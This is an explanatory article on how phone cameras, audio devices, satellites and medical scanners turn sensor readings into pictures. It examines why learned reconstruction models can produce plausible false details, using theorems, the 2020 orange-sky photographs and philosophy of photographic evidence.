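# Direct observation through AI-processed sensors: cameras, sound, satellites and scientific instruments

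## What direct observation is and how a sensor reading becomes a picture

Direct observation means checking a claim by looking or listening for oneself rather than taking someone's word for it. People give it special weight as evidence. The host Meghna Chakrabarti introduced WBUR's January 2025 radio programme *Does a picture prove anything anymore?* by calling what people see "the most powerful confirmation of reality", at least for sighted people.

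People now do much of their looking, though, through devices such as phones, doorbell cameras and satellites. Many of these devices run a learned model, which is software that gets its behaviour from a large set of examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Suppose a person hears that the river behind her town has turned brown, and she points a camera at it to find out. If a learned model helped to make the picture, she has checked partly the river and partly what the model's examples made likely for rivers. How much of each depends on the processing between the lens and the screen.

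In the strictest sense, direct observation means seeing a scene with nothing between it and the eye. The looser sense used here also includes looking at a live video feed or a photograph the observer took herself. The observer chooses what to look at, and no other person describes it to her.

A direct observation is useful as a check because it is independent. An observation is independent of a source if it does not share that source's errors and the source does not control the errors it does have. If the mayor says the river is clean, a phone picture of the river is about as independent of him as seeing it in person, since he has no control over the phone's software. But the picture is not independent of the phone's maker, which matters when the claim also comes from the phone. Apple (2026), announcing the iPhone 18 Pro, described a Camera app mode in which its assistant, Siri, gives users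 information about what is in front of them. A user who doubts an answer can lower the phone and look. Someone who receives only the photograph and the answer a day later has two outputs of one company's software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Raw data are the sensor's readings before software turns them into a picture or sound for people. A raw-data path carries those readings to a person without passing them through a learned model. The path may include other software, and in practice it always does.

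### From the scene to the viewer

Phone photographs are a convenient example because they are so common. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025), a thesis, repeats an estimate from another source that phones produce 94% of the images on the internet. Because the figure is second-hand, it is best read as "most". *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a survey by researchers at Google and York University, describes the steps that turn light into a picture. Phones have changed since then, but *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives much the same list for a conventional camera.

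Light from the scene passes through the lens to the sensor. A phone's tiny lens admits roughly a hundredth of the light that a large professional-style camera collects, and less of it reaches the corners of the sensor than the middle. The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells, usually one per pixel, that turn light into electric charge. The cells respond to brightness but cannot distinguish colours, so the maker lays a mosaic of filters over them that lets only red, green or blue light reach each cell. The raw data is one number per pixel, measuring one colour.

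Even these numbers need some correction. A cell in complete darkness still produces a small positive value, and a few cells on any sensor are dead or stuck. Software subtracts the false reading and gives each bad cell a value calculated from its neighbours.

Next the software fills in the missing colours, a step called demosaicing. A pixel under a red filter has no green or blue reading, so the software estimates both from the pixels around it. Two out of every three colour values in the finished picture are therefore estimates. Delbracio and colleagues write in a footnote that consumers don't suspect that "2/3 of their image is made up". The estimates are usually close because neighbouring points in most scenes have similar colours. They go wrong mainly at sharp edges and in fine patterns.

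Noise is random variation from pixel to pixel. Some of it comes from the electronics and some from light itself, which arrives in separate particles, so a small camera that gathers few of them produces a grainy image. Noise removal smooths out the grain, but smoothing strong enough to remove all of it also removes fine texture and can erase faint but real details. Most phones now take several frames in quick succession and merge them, which reduces noise before any smoothing starts but means the picture combines several moments.

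White balance removes the tint that the light source gives a picture. A sheet of paper looks white under a yellowish bulb because human vision adapts to the bulb's colour. A sensor does not adapt, so the software estimates the colour of the light and scales the red, green and blue values until a white object comes out white.

The camera's final colours then depend a good deal on taste. Specialists tune by eye the tables that set these colours, and Delbracio and colleagues report that a maker may sell the same camera with different settings in different regions, often with a slightly more vivid look in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Two cameras of the same model could therefore show the same wall in different colours without either being faulty. The software also reduces the brightness levels, from as many as 16,384 at the sensor to the 256 or 1,024 that the finished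 picture can hold. Compression then makes the file smaller by discarding variation that people rarely notice, often by storing colour more coarsely than brightness. Finally, the picture appears on a screen that can produce only some of the colours people can see, and the viewer's eyes are adapting to the light in the room.

No stage of this chain produces an unprocessed picture. Before the missing colours are filled in, the raw data is a dim mosaic of single-colour dots, and what anyone sees on opening a raw file on a computer depends on how a program sets the white balance and brightness. Bogost (2020), in *Your Phone Wasn’t Built for the Apocalypse*, an article for The Atlantic, concluded that "there is no such thing as an unfiltered image, just differently filtered ones." That is right, but it still matters which filter was used and whether anybody can work out what it did.

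### Fixed processing and learned reconstruction

Fixed processing applies the same human-written rules to every scene. Learned reconstruction uses a model trained on examples to produce a picture or sound from incomplete or noisy readings.

Many steps in the chain can be done by either a fixed rule or a trained neural network. To fill in a missing green value, a fixed rule might average the green readings nearby, giving more weight to pixels that resemble the one in question. A neural network puts in the value that tended to go with such surroundings in its training pictures. Networks are used because they often do better on ordinary scenes. A bad average tends to produce blur or coloured fringes, which look like mistakes, but a network can also produce a hallucination, a sharp and plausible detail that is false.

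One camera can combine learned and fixed steps. In the baseline processing chain of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), neural networks remove noise and fill in colours, while a fixed table of nine numbers converts the sensor's colours to standard ones. The researchers name the two learned steps as the main source of distortion, but this does not show that networks distort more than fixed rules would in the same steps. The fixed colour steps are reversible and do not alter shapes, whereas noise removal and colour filling have to discard or add information, whether a network or a fixed rule is used. Learned models also have the most to offer in these two steps, so they tend to be used where distortion is hardest to undo.

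According to *DemosaicFormer* (2024), many studies go beyond replacing single steps and use one neural network for the main processing from raw data to colour picture. This design leaves no separate white-balance setting for an outsider to inspect or reverse.

### The orange skies of September 2020

On Wednesday 9 September 2020, wildfire smoke turned the daytime sky over the San Francisco Bay Area orange, because smoke particles let red and orange light through more easily than blue. The Los Angeles Times' *Wildfires turned Bay Area skies orange* (2020) reported that day that the rich orange and red tones were not appearing in cellphone snapshots. Teri Archibald, an artist, posted pictures of the sky over Daly City from her Canon camera and her iPhone, and complained that the phone "keeps auto color correcting it". The Independent's *Those horrifying photos of San Francisco after wildfires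 could be even worse* reported her pictures and blamed automatic white balance on both iPhones and Android phones. Bogost wrote that in some photographs the sky came out mostly grey, like an overcast day.

His explanation is that white balance had nothing to calibrate against. The tint covered everything in view, so the software treated the whole scene as neutral and removed the tint. White balance is meant to remove the colour of the light, but the light really was orange that day, and people wanted to show it.

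Jay Clendenin, a staff photographer, gave the Los Angeles Times a somewhat different account, in which the camera identifies part of the scene as sky and shifts it towards blue. This would require software that recognises what is in the scene, whereas Bogost's version needs only a simple fixed rule. Vice's *Your Phone Isn't Capturing the Reality of Wildfires*, about a later fire with the same problem, is closer to Clendenin's account. It explains that phone makers train their algorithms on millions of images, mostly of normal conditions, which makes the output look more normal. Many of these routines are trade secrets, so outsiders cannot easily tell which account fits which phone.

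A fixed rule can produce a grey sky, so fixed processing does not guarantee a truthful picture, but anyone who knows the rule can work out which scenes will defeat it. That is much harder for a learned model, even a small one. *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (Afifi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at Samsung that has only about 5,000 adjustable numbers and estimates only the colour of the light. It uses the colours in the raw image, the time and place of the photograph, which show how near the moment is to sunrise, noon or sunset, and camera settings that help to tell indoors from outdoors. Noon light falls in a different range of colours from sunset light, so on most days knowing the time improves the estimate. Under the smoke it would, at a guess, have made the estimate worse, because the model would have treated orange light at noon as unlikely.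 The researchers took 3,224 photographs for training and testing, and the weather they name is sun, cloud, rain and snow, not smoke.

The same work shows that the "right" colour is a matter of choice even on ordinary days. The researchers corrected the colours of each scene in two ways. For one version, they used a chart with grey patches, photographed in the scene, as the reference. For the other, the photographer who had been there adjusted the colours until the picture looked natural. Twenty people compared the versions and picked the photographer's in 71.95% of trials. Human eyes adapt only partly to tinted light, so a person at sunset still sees some of the warmth that a full correction to the chart removes.

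Camera makers appeal to this gap between measuring and seeing when they defend learned processing. In Domus' 2024 interview *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google*, Michael Specht, who manages the Pixel camera at Google, argued that a low-light photograph of a moving subject has noise and blur that his eyes never saw, and that AI can help "restore the image to match what I saw". He has a point, since the noise comes from the sensor and a grainy picture is no closer to his experience. But nothing in the phone recorded what Specht saw. The model can supply only what such scenes usually look like, which is least reliable when something unusual happens, and that is when people most want a picture as a check.

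People who corrected the orange sky by hand had the opposite problem. The reporter Sarah Frier posted washed-out iPhone pictures and then revised versions that she said showed what it "really looks like". The Los Angeles Times told readers to move the iPhone's "warmth" slider. Somebody who moves a slider until the picture matches her memory can show other people what she remembers, but she can't use the picture to check her memory, because the colour now comes from that memory. Robin Sloan, a writer in Oakland, took one picture with the iPhone's own camera and another with an app that allows manual settings, and told Bogost that reality was "about halfway between them". A third picture, from a Sony camera set to "daylight", looked much stranger than the scene did in person.

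PetaPixel's *Smartphones are Ruining Wildfire Sky Photos with Auto White Balance* (2020) recommended an app that either lets the user choose the white balance or saves raw files. Choosing by hand replaces the phone's judgement with the user's. A raw file stores the sensor readings from before any white balance adjustment. If someone keeps the file, another person can reprocess the picture with a different white balance and see how much of the orange depends on that setting. This is a raw-data path as long as the program that opens the file uses fixed processing.

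Apple has since come close to offering ordinary users such a path. In an optional Reference mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, the camera signs its sensor data by attaching a code that exposes later tampering. Apple's servers then develop the data into a reference image for comparison with the ordinary photograph. Apple did not say in its announcement whether any of this development uses a learned model. If it does, the signature can still show whether the readings were altered after signing, but the reference image does not provide a raw-data path.

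### Sound, satellites and scanners

Sound goes through a similar chain. Air moves a membrane in the microphone, the device turns the movement into a stream of numbers, and software cleans and compresses the stream before a loudspeaker turns it back into moving air. Much of the processing separates one sound from another. Apple's Audio Mix, for instance, has algorithms that make voices clearer and can also isolate music. Software that isolates a voice has to treat every other sound as background, which sometimes includes sounds the listener needed to hear.

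Satellite sensors also measure light that the human eye cannot detect. *Multisource Remote Sensing and Geospatial Analysis of Vineyard Wildfire Impacts and Exposure* (2026), a study of California's 2019 Kincade Fire, shows Sentinel-2 satellite pictures from the same dates in two versions. One is in true colour, and the other uses visible colours to represent shortwave infrared, which makes active fire and burnt ground stand out. The study includes the pictures of the fire burning only for context and does not use them to calculate fire severity. Because people cannot see shortwave infrared, nobody can compare the infrared version with a memory of the scene, as Sloan did with his two pictures of the sky.

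Medical scanners are even further from ordinary sight. A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through the body from many directions, and an MRI scanner picks up faint radio signals. Neither set of readings looks like an organ. Software has to compute the whole picture from them, and a doctor who doubts the picture cannot simply look at the organ instead.

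## How learned reconstruction fills in what was not measured

The software in a CT scanner or a phone camera has to work backwards from the sensor's readings to a scene that could have produced them. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem and usually write it as

y = f(x) + e

Here x is the scene, stored as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each point, and y is the list of readings. The forward model, f, describes how a scene produces the sensor's readings. For a camera it includes the blur of the lens and the colour filter over each cell. The last term, e, is noise. Anyone who knows f can calculate the readings a given scene would produce, apart from the noise. Working out the scene from the readings is harder, because many scenes can produce the same readings.

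Different scenes can produce the same sensor reading. Suppose a sensor reports only the sum of two pixels' brightnesses, and the reading is 10. The scene could be (5,5), (9,1) or (2,8). Adding 3 to one pixel and subtracting 3 from the other changes the scene but leaves the reading at 10. All the changes that leave the readings the same make up the null space. The sensor cannot detect any of them, and neither can software that receives only those readings. Real null spaces can be very large. If a sensor averages each block of 16 pixels into a single reading, there are 15 independent ways to change each block without affecting the data.

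Noise hides further changes in the scene. If it can move the two-pixel reading by up to 1 in either direction, a reading of 10 could come from a scene whose two pixels add up to 9.5 or 10.5. More generally, *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves that a false detail can fit the data only if it changes the readings by at most twice the largest possible noise.

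Most scenes that fit a reading are unrealistic. A brain scan covered in random speckle may match the scanner's readings, but no brain looks like that. The feasible set contains only the realistic scenes that fit. In the example, suppose just two are realistic: (5,5), an even grey, and (9,1), a bright point next to a dark one. They differ by 4 in each pixel, so the distance between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66. This is the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two of its members.

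Because nobody can list all the realistic scenes for a real camera or scanner, reconstruction software relies on a prior, which is an assumption about which scenes are likely before the readings are considered. An engineer can write the prior as a rule, for instance that neighbouring points tend to be alike. In learned reconstruction, the prior comes from training examples, and there is no written rule to consult.

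### How a model arrives at one picture

Engineers usually train a reconstruction network on pairs of known pictures and their readings, adjusting the network until its outputs come as close as possible to the known pictures. If they measure closeness by squared error, and several scenes share a reading, the best output is the average of those scenes, weighted by how likely each one is. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) points out that an average of valid pictures is often not a valid picture, which is why this kind of training tends to produce blur. If the two scenes in the example are equally likely, their average is (7,3). It fits the reading of 10 and is off by 2.83 whichever scene is real, but no realistic scene looks like it.

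A model can also return the single most likely scene. This avoids the blur but favours whatever is common. Blau and Michaeli tried it on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, from a collection in which about one picture in eleven was blank. As they increased the noise, more of the results came out as clean, plausible blank squares, even where the original had contained a digit. The likely reason is that every handwritten 8 is slightly different while all blank pictures are identical, so a blank can be the most likely single picture even though most of the originals contain a digit.

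A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, produces a scene partly at random. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, which it has learned to do from example pictures. The readings guide these steps towards a scene that fits them. A different random start can lead to a different scene. Ideally, the model would return each scene as often as that scene is the true one for those readings. For a reading of 10, where (5,5) and (9,1) are equally likely, an ideal model would return each half the time and be wrong half the time.

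With both scenes equally likely, the options compare as follows.

| Output for a reading of 10 | Error if the scene is (5,5) | Error if the scene is (9,1) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average, (7,3) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8 |
| Always (5,5) | 0 | 5.66 | 16 |
| (5,5) or (9,1) at random | 0 or 5.66 | 0 or 5.66 | 16 |

The average has the smallest squared error and is never off by more than 2.83, but it shows a moderate contrast that neither scene has. A model that returns (9,1) produces a sharp picture that is either exactly right or off by 5.66, and a viewer can't tell which from the picture alone.

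### The trade-off between realism and accuracy

Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict also arises with measures of error other than squared error. They measured accuracy by distortion, the average difference between a method's output and the true picture. They measured realism by how well the best possible judge could tell the method's outputs from natural pictures. Realism is perfect if the judge does no better than chance. Realism in this sense describes the outputs as a group, regardless of whether any of them matches its scene, so a method that ignored the sensor and returned a random natural photograph each time would be perfectly realistic.

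Their theorem shows that as the permitted distortion shrinks, the best realism any method can reach gets worse or stays the same, whichever measure of distortion one uses. The conflict between accuracy and realism is most severe at the two extremes. A method that is already very accurate has to give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy, and the reverse is true of one that already looks very realistic. The conflict arises only when the sensor's readings leave more than one scene possible.

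They also showed that perfect realism requires at most twice the smallest achievable squared error. The table shows this worst case, with an error of 16 for the random choice and 8 for the average. The error doubles because the true scene and the randomly chosen one vary independently around the average, and their variations add up. Better methods can sometimes achieve perfect realism with less error.

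Blau and Michaeli also tested this in practice by comparing 16 methods for enlarging pictures by a factor of four. On all six measures of distortion they used, no method combined the best accuracy with the best realism. The most realistic methods had a root-mean-square error nearly 1.4 times that of the most accurate ones, which corresponds to nearly double the average squared error. These methods are old, but the theorem does not depend on the method. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, a 2026 survey, still builds on Blau and Michaeli's definition of realism when it extends the problem to compression.

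The developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for realism. In one common design, a second network is trained to distinguish the first network's outputs from real pictures, and training penalises the first network both for inaccuracy and for outputs that the second identifies as generated. Blau and Michaeli varied the weight of the second penalty in a network that removed noise from images of digits. As they raised it, the results went gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. Someone who buys a device with such a network sees only the finished picture and has no way to find out what weight was used.

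In *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024), Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues at the health technology company Verily reach a similar result for uncertainty, meaning how widely a method's errors spread for given readings. The readings leave some uncertainty about the scene, and no method can get below it. The researchers prove that a perfectly realistic method has at least twice this minimum. Their standard of realism is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's, since the outputs have to match the scenes that are possible for each reading. They tested methods that enlarge pictures and methods that fill in missing areas, including diffusion models, and found none with both high realism and low uncertainty.

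The tests have two limitations. Nobody can yet calculate this kind of uncertainty accurately for whole pictures, so Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound instead. They also treat more uncertainty as more hallucination, even though the spread of errors doesn't measure how many details are false. Their sample pictures do contain more invented content as realism increases, but a few samples are weaker evidence than a count of false details would be.

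### Limits that apply to every method

The realism and uncertainty results describe averages over many pictures. Someone checking a claim usually has one picture, and the theorems of Iagaru and colleagues are closer to that situation. They assume a method whose outputs are realistic, consistent and concentrated. An output is consistent if putting it back through the forward model reproduces the actual readings to within the noise. Outputs are concentrated if the method gives nearly the same picture every time for the same readings. A buyer would want all three properties in a camera or scanner.

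The theorem is that such a method must hallucinate. For any size of detail below half the diameter of the feasible set, the method produces a false detail of that size on some possible true scene. If two realistic scenes both fit the readings and lie as far apart as possible, any single output must be at least half the diameter away from one of them. If that scene is the real one, the output is wrong by at least that much. Because the output is realistic and fits the readings, the error appears as a believable detail.

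The size of false details also has an upper limit. A realistic and consistent output belongs to the same feasible set as the true scene, so its distance from the true scene cannot exceed the diameter of that set. Iagaru and colleagues call the largest diameter over all possible readings the worst-case kernel size ("kernel" is another word for null space), and no consistent method with realistic outputs can hallucinate a detail larger than this. In the two-pixel example, the theorem guarantees false details of up to 2.83, and the upper limit is 5.66. A method that always returns (5,5) reaches that limit whenever the scene is (9,1).

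The theorem guarantees a hallucination for some possible scene, not necessarily the one in front of the camera, and it does not give the probability of encountering such a scene. The size of a hallucination is also measured as a mathematical distance, and a small distance can matter a great deal. A tumour may take up very few pixels, so Iagaru and colleagues often measure distance only within a chosen region of the picture.

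The theorem does not apply to a method that lacks one of the three properties. A method that returns the average, (7,3), is exempt because that answer is not realistic, although it is still off by 2.83. A method that returned both (5,5) and (9,1) would be exempt because its outputs are not concentrated. This is probably the most useful answer for somebody checking a claim, since it shows what the sensor could not determine. A diffusion model can produce such a spread if it is run several times, but the theorem applies again if the device displays only one of the results.

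Accuracy on one scene can cause a hallucination on another. If a method returns (9,1) for a reading of 10, it is correct when the scene is (9,1) but adds a false bright point when the scene is (5,5). Iagaru and colleagues give an exact condition for when a consistent method hallucinates a given detail. Their work builds on *The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2025), which showed that being too accurate on particular scenes leads to hallucinations with high probability when the readings do not determine the scene. Engineers often add noise during training so that small disturbances will not change the output, but a method that is too stable in this way must also hallucinate. Reducing the unavoidable errors requires changing the problem itself, for example by taking more measurements or reducing the noise.

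### The digit experiment

Iagaru and colleagues checked the theory on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. They blurred and shrank the pictures from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained the same network three times to restore them, with noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. They withheld the digits 1, 3 and 4 from training, because real training sets also lack some of the scenes a device will record. Then they counted the hallucinations in the first 100 test pictures by eye.

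The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations and accurately restored even the withheld digits. The network trained with noise of 0.3 produced some hallucinations, and the one trained with noise of 0.6 produced more frequent and more serious ones. In one example, the network trained at 0.6 turned a 4 into a 9.

The difference comes from the feasible sets. No two pictures in the collection shrink to exactly the same small picture, so without noise every reading matches only one picture and the worst-case kernel size is zero. But the closest small pictures differ by only 0.2 to 0.4, and noise of about that strength makes some of them impossible to tell apart. The network's design and the training digits stayed the same throughout, which is good evidence that the quality of the data, rather than a badly built network, produced the hallucinations here.

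The experiment was small, with one type of network and 100 pictures that people judged by eye, some of them ambiguous. The perfect result without noise also depends on the collection being finite. If it included every way of writing a digit, some pairs would presumably be much closer together. Still, all the outputs of the networks trained with noise were consistent with the readings, including the false 9, so comparing that picture with its data would not have exposed the hallucination.

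The size of a feasible set is hard to measure for larger pictures. The obvious approach is to search a collection of real pictures for two very different ones that fit the same readings. This can only underestimate the diameter, because any collection leaves out some realistic scenes. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain scan slices and found no pair with similar enough readings, so they had to make pairs by pasting details into scans. The search worked better on small patches of satellite pictures, where a diffusion model's errors were often close to the lower limit of half the estimated diameter. The researchers suggest that the model was predicting something near the middle of the feasible set and so leaving out sharp detail, much like the (7,3) answer.

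### When an error counts as a hallucination

Iagaru and colleagues' definition of a hallucination requires a set of realistic scenes and a way to measure distance. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, base theirs on how the error appears to the person looking at the picture. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible error. It is impactful if it makes the device perform worse at its task and benign if it has no significant effect. Errors that are obvious and traceable to a known fault of the device are not hallucinations, however much harm they do.

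The researchers illustrate the definition with two CT images. The first, taken from too narrow a range of angles, has streaks that can spoil a diagnosis, but people can see the streaks and know what causes them. For the second, the researchers reduced a scan's resolution fourfold and used a model to enlarge it. The enlarged image shows two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient did not have. These errors became evident only when the researchers compared the image with one made from the full data by a conventional method. The errors in both images count as impactful, but only those in the second count as hallucinations.

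Under this definition, the same false detail can be a hallucination for a patient and an obvious mistake for a radiologist. Granstedt and colleagues accept this, and say that the threshold for "plausible" probably depends on both the observer and the task. This makes hallucinations difficult to count. *HalluGen* (2025), which creates artificial hallucinations for testing image restoration, reports that experts disagree a good deal when they label real ones. The mathematical definition does not depend on an observer, but somebody still has to choose which scenes are realistic and how large a difference matters. Iagaru and colleagues acknowledge this and leave specialists in each field to decide how large a difference is harmful.

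Invented texture in a part of a scan that nobody is examining is a benign hallucination because it doesn't affect the current diagnosis, but Granstedt and colleagues warn that it can matter if a doctor later uses the image for another purpose. The same risk applies to ordinary photographs, which people often use as evidence of things they were not meant to record.

### The case for learned priors

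Older methods also rely on assumptions. As Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues note in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020), software that computes cross-sections of an object typically uses prior knowledge of the object, because the readings alone do not determine the image. Without any assumption, there would be no basis for choosing a plausible image of a brain over one covered in speckle. The half-diameter limit applies to older methods too. Iagaru and colleagues specifically mention total variation, a hand-designed prior that favours images with flat areas and few edges.

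A learned prior is often a better assumption than a hand-designed one. In *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, a paper for astronomers, Sampson and Melchior (2023) describe the results of recent generative models as "far superior to conventional regularizers", the older hand-designed priors. They say in the same summary that hallucinations are inescapable with deep networks.

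The two-pixel sensor shows how both can be true. Suppose it photographs stars, and nine out of ten scenes with a reading of 10 are (9,1), a star against a dark sky, while the tenth is (5,5), with no star. A hand-written rule that neighbouring pixels should be alike returns (5,5) and erases the star in nine cases out of ten. A model that has learned from star pictures to return (9,1) is wrong only once in ten, which cuts the average squared error from 28.8 to 3.2. That gain is well worth taking, but the remaining errors all fall on the uncommon scene, where the model adds a star that does not exist. Granstedt and colleagues raise the same concern about medicine, where even a large training set may lack rare abnormalities.

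They also argue that the errors of conventional methods are easier to tolerate because they are predictable. A radiologist who suspects that smoothing has blurred a lesion can turn the smoothing off and look again.

Granstedt and colleagues suggest that a learned model could lead to worse outcomes for patients even if it makes fewer harmful errors than the method it replaces, because doctors are less likely to notice its errors. They illustrate this with a mock diagram but give no measurements. Testing it would require counting the errors that doctors miss, which average error does not measure.

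## What a processed picture can prove, and whether looking at it is seeing

A processed picture can't be better evidence about the scene than the sensor readings it was made from, although a learned model can make a camera or scanner right more often. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that applies to both fixed and learned processing.

### The data-processing inequality

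Let X be the scene, Y the sensor's readings and Z the finished picture. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing the readings reduces uncertainty about the scene, averaged over all the cases that might come up. It is zero if the two are unrelated. If the software receives nothing about the scene except the readings, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The picture holds at most as much information about the scene as the readings do. Because the software made the picture from the readings, a person who has both knows no more about the scene than a person who has only the readings. The readings and picture together therefore hold I(X;Y), the same information about the scene as the readings alone. This total also equals the information in the picture plus whatever the readings would add to it. That addition can't be negative, so the picture can't hold more than I(X;Y). The random numbers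 in a diffusion model don't change this, since they are unrelated to the scene.

A learned model can add only assumptions about scenes in general. Granstedt and colleagues describe how, in scans that use less radiation or fewer measurements, the model makes up for the lost information with prior assumptions "not specific to the person being scanned". Their most extreme example is software that turns a PET scan, which maps a radioactive tracer in the body, into a CT scan. Because the physics of the two scanners is so different, the researchers expect hallucinations and advise against using generative models for this conversion.

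Processing is still useful. Few people could read anything from a grid of raw numbers, and Granstedt and colleagues note that a prior can help people perform better with an image even though it adds no information. The theorem also assumes that the readings are the software's only source on this scene. That assumption fails if the training pictures show the same object, as with phone photographs of the moon, which always turns nearly the same face to the Earth. A model could then add a real crater that the sensor missed. But the evidence for the crater would be the old pictures, and the model would still add it if the crater had disappeared since they were taken.

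### The number plate

Suppose a security camera records a blurred number plate, and one character is either a 3 or an 8. The readings are twice as likely to come from a 3 as from an 8, so they favour 3 by 2 to 1. The model, however, learned from plates on which 8 appeared in that position nine times as often as 3. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying the odds:

9 × 1/2 = 4.5

The odds are now 4.5 to 1 for an 8, a probability of about 82%, so the software displays a crisp 8 even though the sensor data alone favored a 3.

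An investigator who treats the picture as fresh evidence can count the prior twice. If she already knew that 8s are nine times as common there, and multiplied those odds by the model's 4.5, she would get 40.5 to 1 instead of the correct 4.5 to 1. She would also wrongly believe that the camera's evidence supports an 8.

The picture may contain no evidence at all. Suppose the blur allows only two kinds of reading, one that favours 3 by 2 to 1 and one that favours 8 by 2 to 1. With the second kind the odds for an 8 rise to 18 to 1, so the model displays an 8 either way. Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, describes a definition of information that covers this case. Don Fallis borrowed it from Brian Skyrms to explain the harm done by deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings. Under this definition, a signal carries the information that something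 is true only if the signal is more likely when it is true than when it is false. The displayed 8 fails this test because it appears whichever character is on the plate. Fallis worries that deepfakes make genuine videos less informative by making it more likely that a video of an event exists even if the event never happened. A learned camera can have a similar effect without anybody trying to deceive.

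If the training plates resemble the plates the camera photographs, 8 is the best guess. The model that always displays an 8 is right about 90% of the time, while a system that used only the readings would be right two thirds of the time. A car park that bills thousands of drivers would do better with the model.

But people usually check a plate because a driver disputes a bill or a witness reports a car that should have been somewhere else, and these cases probably include a higher share of unusual plates. If 3 and 8 are equally common among the plates being checked, the model is right half the time. The readings alone are still right two thirds of the time, so the prior that improved accuracy on average reduces it here.

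A prior suited to disputed cases would solve this problem, but when the camera takes the picture, nobody knows which cases people will dispute. Nobody can change the prior later if the software outputs only a single crisp character. If it reported the 2 to 1 ratio instead, the investigator could combine that with whatever else she knew about the car. The crispness itself can also mislead people. Granstedt and colleagues warn that neural network reconstructions can lead readers to overestimate how useful a scan is for diagnosis, however good the underlying measurements were.

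### How many witnesses ten phones are worth

More pictures help less than one might expect if the same model processed all of them. Suppose n phones each estimate the same quantity, such as the brownness of a river on some scale. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average out to zero, each has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the n estimates then has an error variance of

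σ²(n + n(n − 1)r) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The first n in the bracket comes from the phones' individual errors, and n(n − 1)r comes from the pairs. The average of k fully independent phones would have an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent witnesses:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten phones whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent witnesses. Adding more phones barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. A person on the river bank who is as accurate as one phone, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would raise the total from 1.8 to 2.8, provided that her report and the phones' combined report are suitably weighted.

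The r in the formula is the correlation of errors, not of answers. Ten phones that all show a brown river because the river is brown share no error. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and r probably changes with the scene. On an ordinary scene, much of the remaining error may be sensor noise, which differs from phone to phone, while on a strange one the errors may come mostly from a shared prior. If r were 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, ten phones would count as 5.3 and 1.1 witnesses. Fixed processing can also make errors correlated. Under the orange sky of 2020, a hundred grey pictures from the same kind of phone would have been hardly better evidence of a grey sky than one.

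### Seeing through photographs

Philosophers have asked what kind of evidence a photograph provides, and whether a person who looks at one sees the thing itself. *Transparent Pictures* (Walton, 1984) argues that she literally does. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, a reply to a critic, Walton (1986) wrote that he occasionally sees his great-grandfather, who died before Walton was born.

Walton's argument starts from what photographs share with ordinary sight. A photograph depends on the scene, so if the great-grandfather had been smiling, the photograph would show a smile. This doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, whereas a painter paints what she thinks is there. People also make the same sort of mistakes with photographs as they do when looking directly. Someone looking at a photograph might mistake a house for a barn, while someone reading a description is more likely to misread "house"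 as "horse".

The number plate fails Walton's standard of dependence. If the model displays an 8 whichever character is there, the viewer does not see that character. She may well see the car, because the readings do determine the shape and colour displayed. A processed picture can therefore be transparent in some details but not in others. In *Seeing Through Photographs*, Mizrahi (2021) defends Walton's view and applies it to digital cameras, arguing that each pixel corresponds to light that came through the lens. Ordinary demosaicing already loosens that correspondence a little, but it works only from light from the scene, whereas a learned model also relies on light from other scenes.

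Walton's other two conditions do not exclude the learned picture. Nobody at the camera company had any beliefs about this plate. In *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, Magnus (2023) makes the same point about pictures generated from text. He asked an image generator for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and got a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on his head. The face came from the training pictures, which include photographs of Lincoln, and not from a decision by Magnus or the engineers. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the generated nose would look different too.

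Magnus denies that he saw Lincoln because the picture fails the condition about mistakes. When he typed "Ehbruham Lynkon" instead, the man in the picture did not look much like Lincoln. Misspelling a thing's name does not cause mistakes in people who are looking at it. This answer does not help with a camera whose model takes no text, since a tired person at dusk can also mistake a 3 for an 8. The picture from such a camera fails only the condition about dependence, and a viewer can't judge that from the picture. Magnus's argument about the nose does help locate the problem, which is that the false 8 depends on the real number plates in the training set rather than the one being photographed.

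The philosophers Cohen and Meskin argue in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* that no photograph is transparent, because seeing something requires a process that carries information about where the thing is in relation to the viewer. A mirror provides this information, but a photograph does not, since a person can move it across the room without changing the image. They extend the argument to live video, because somebody could move the monitor twenty feet on a longer cable without changing the picture. A phone used as a viewfinder seems different, because the camera and screen move together. It might meet their condition, but so would a false 8 in the right place on the screen, so the condition does not distinguish learned processing from other kinds.

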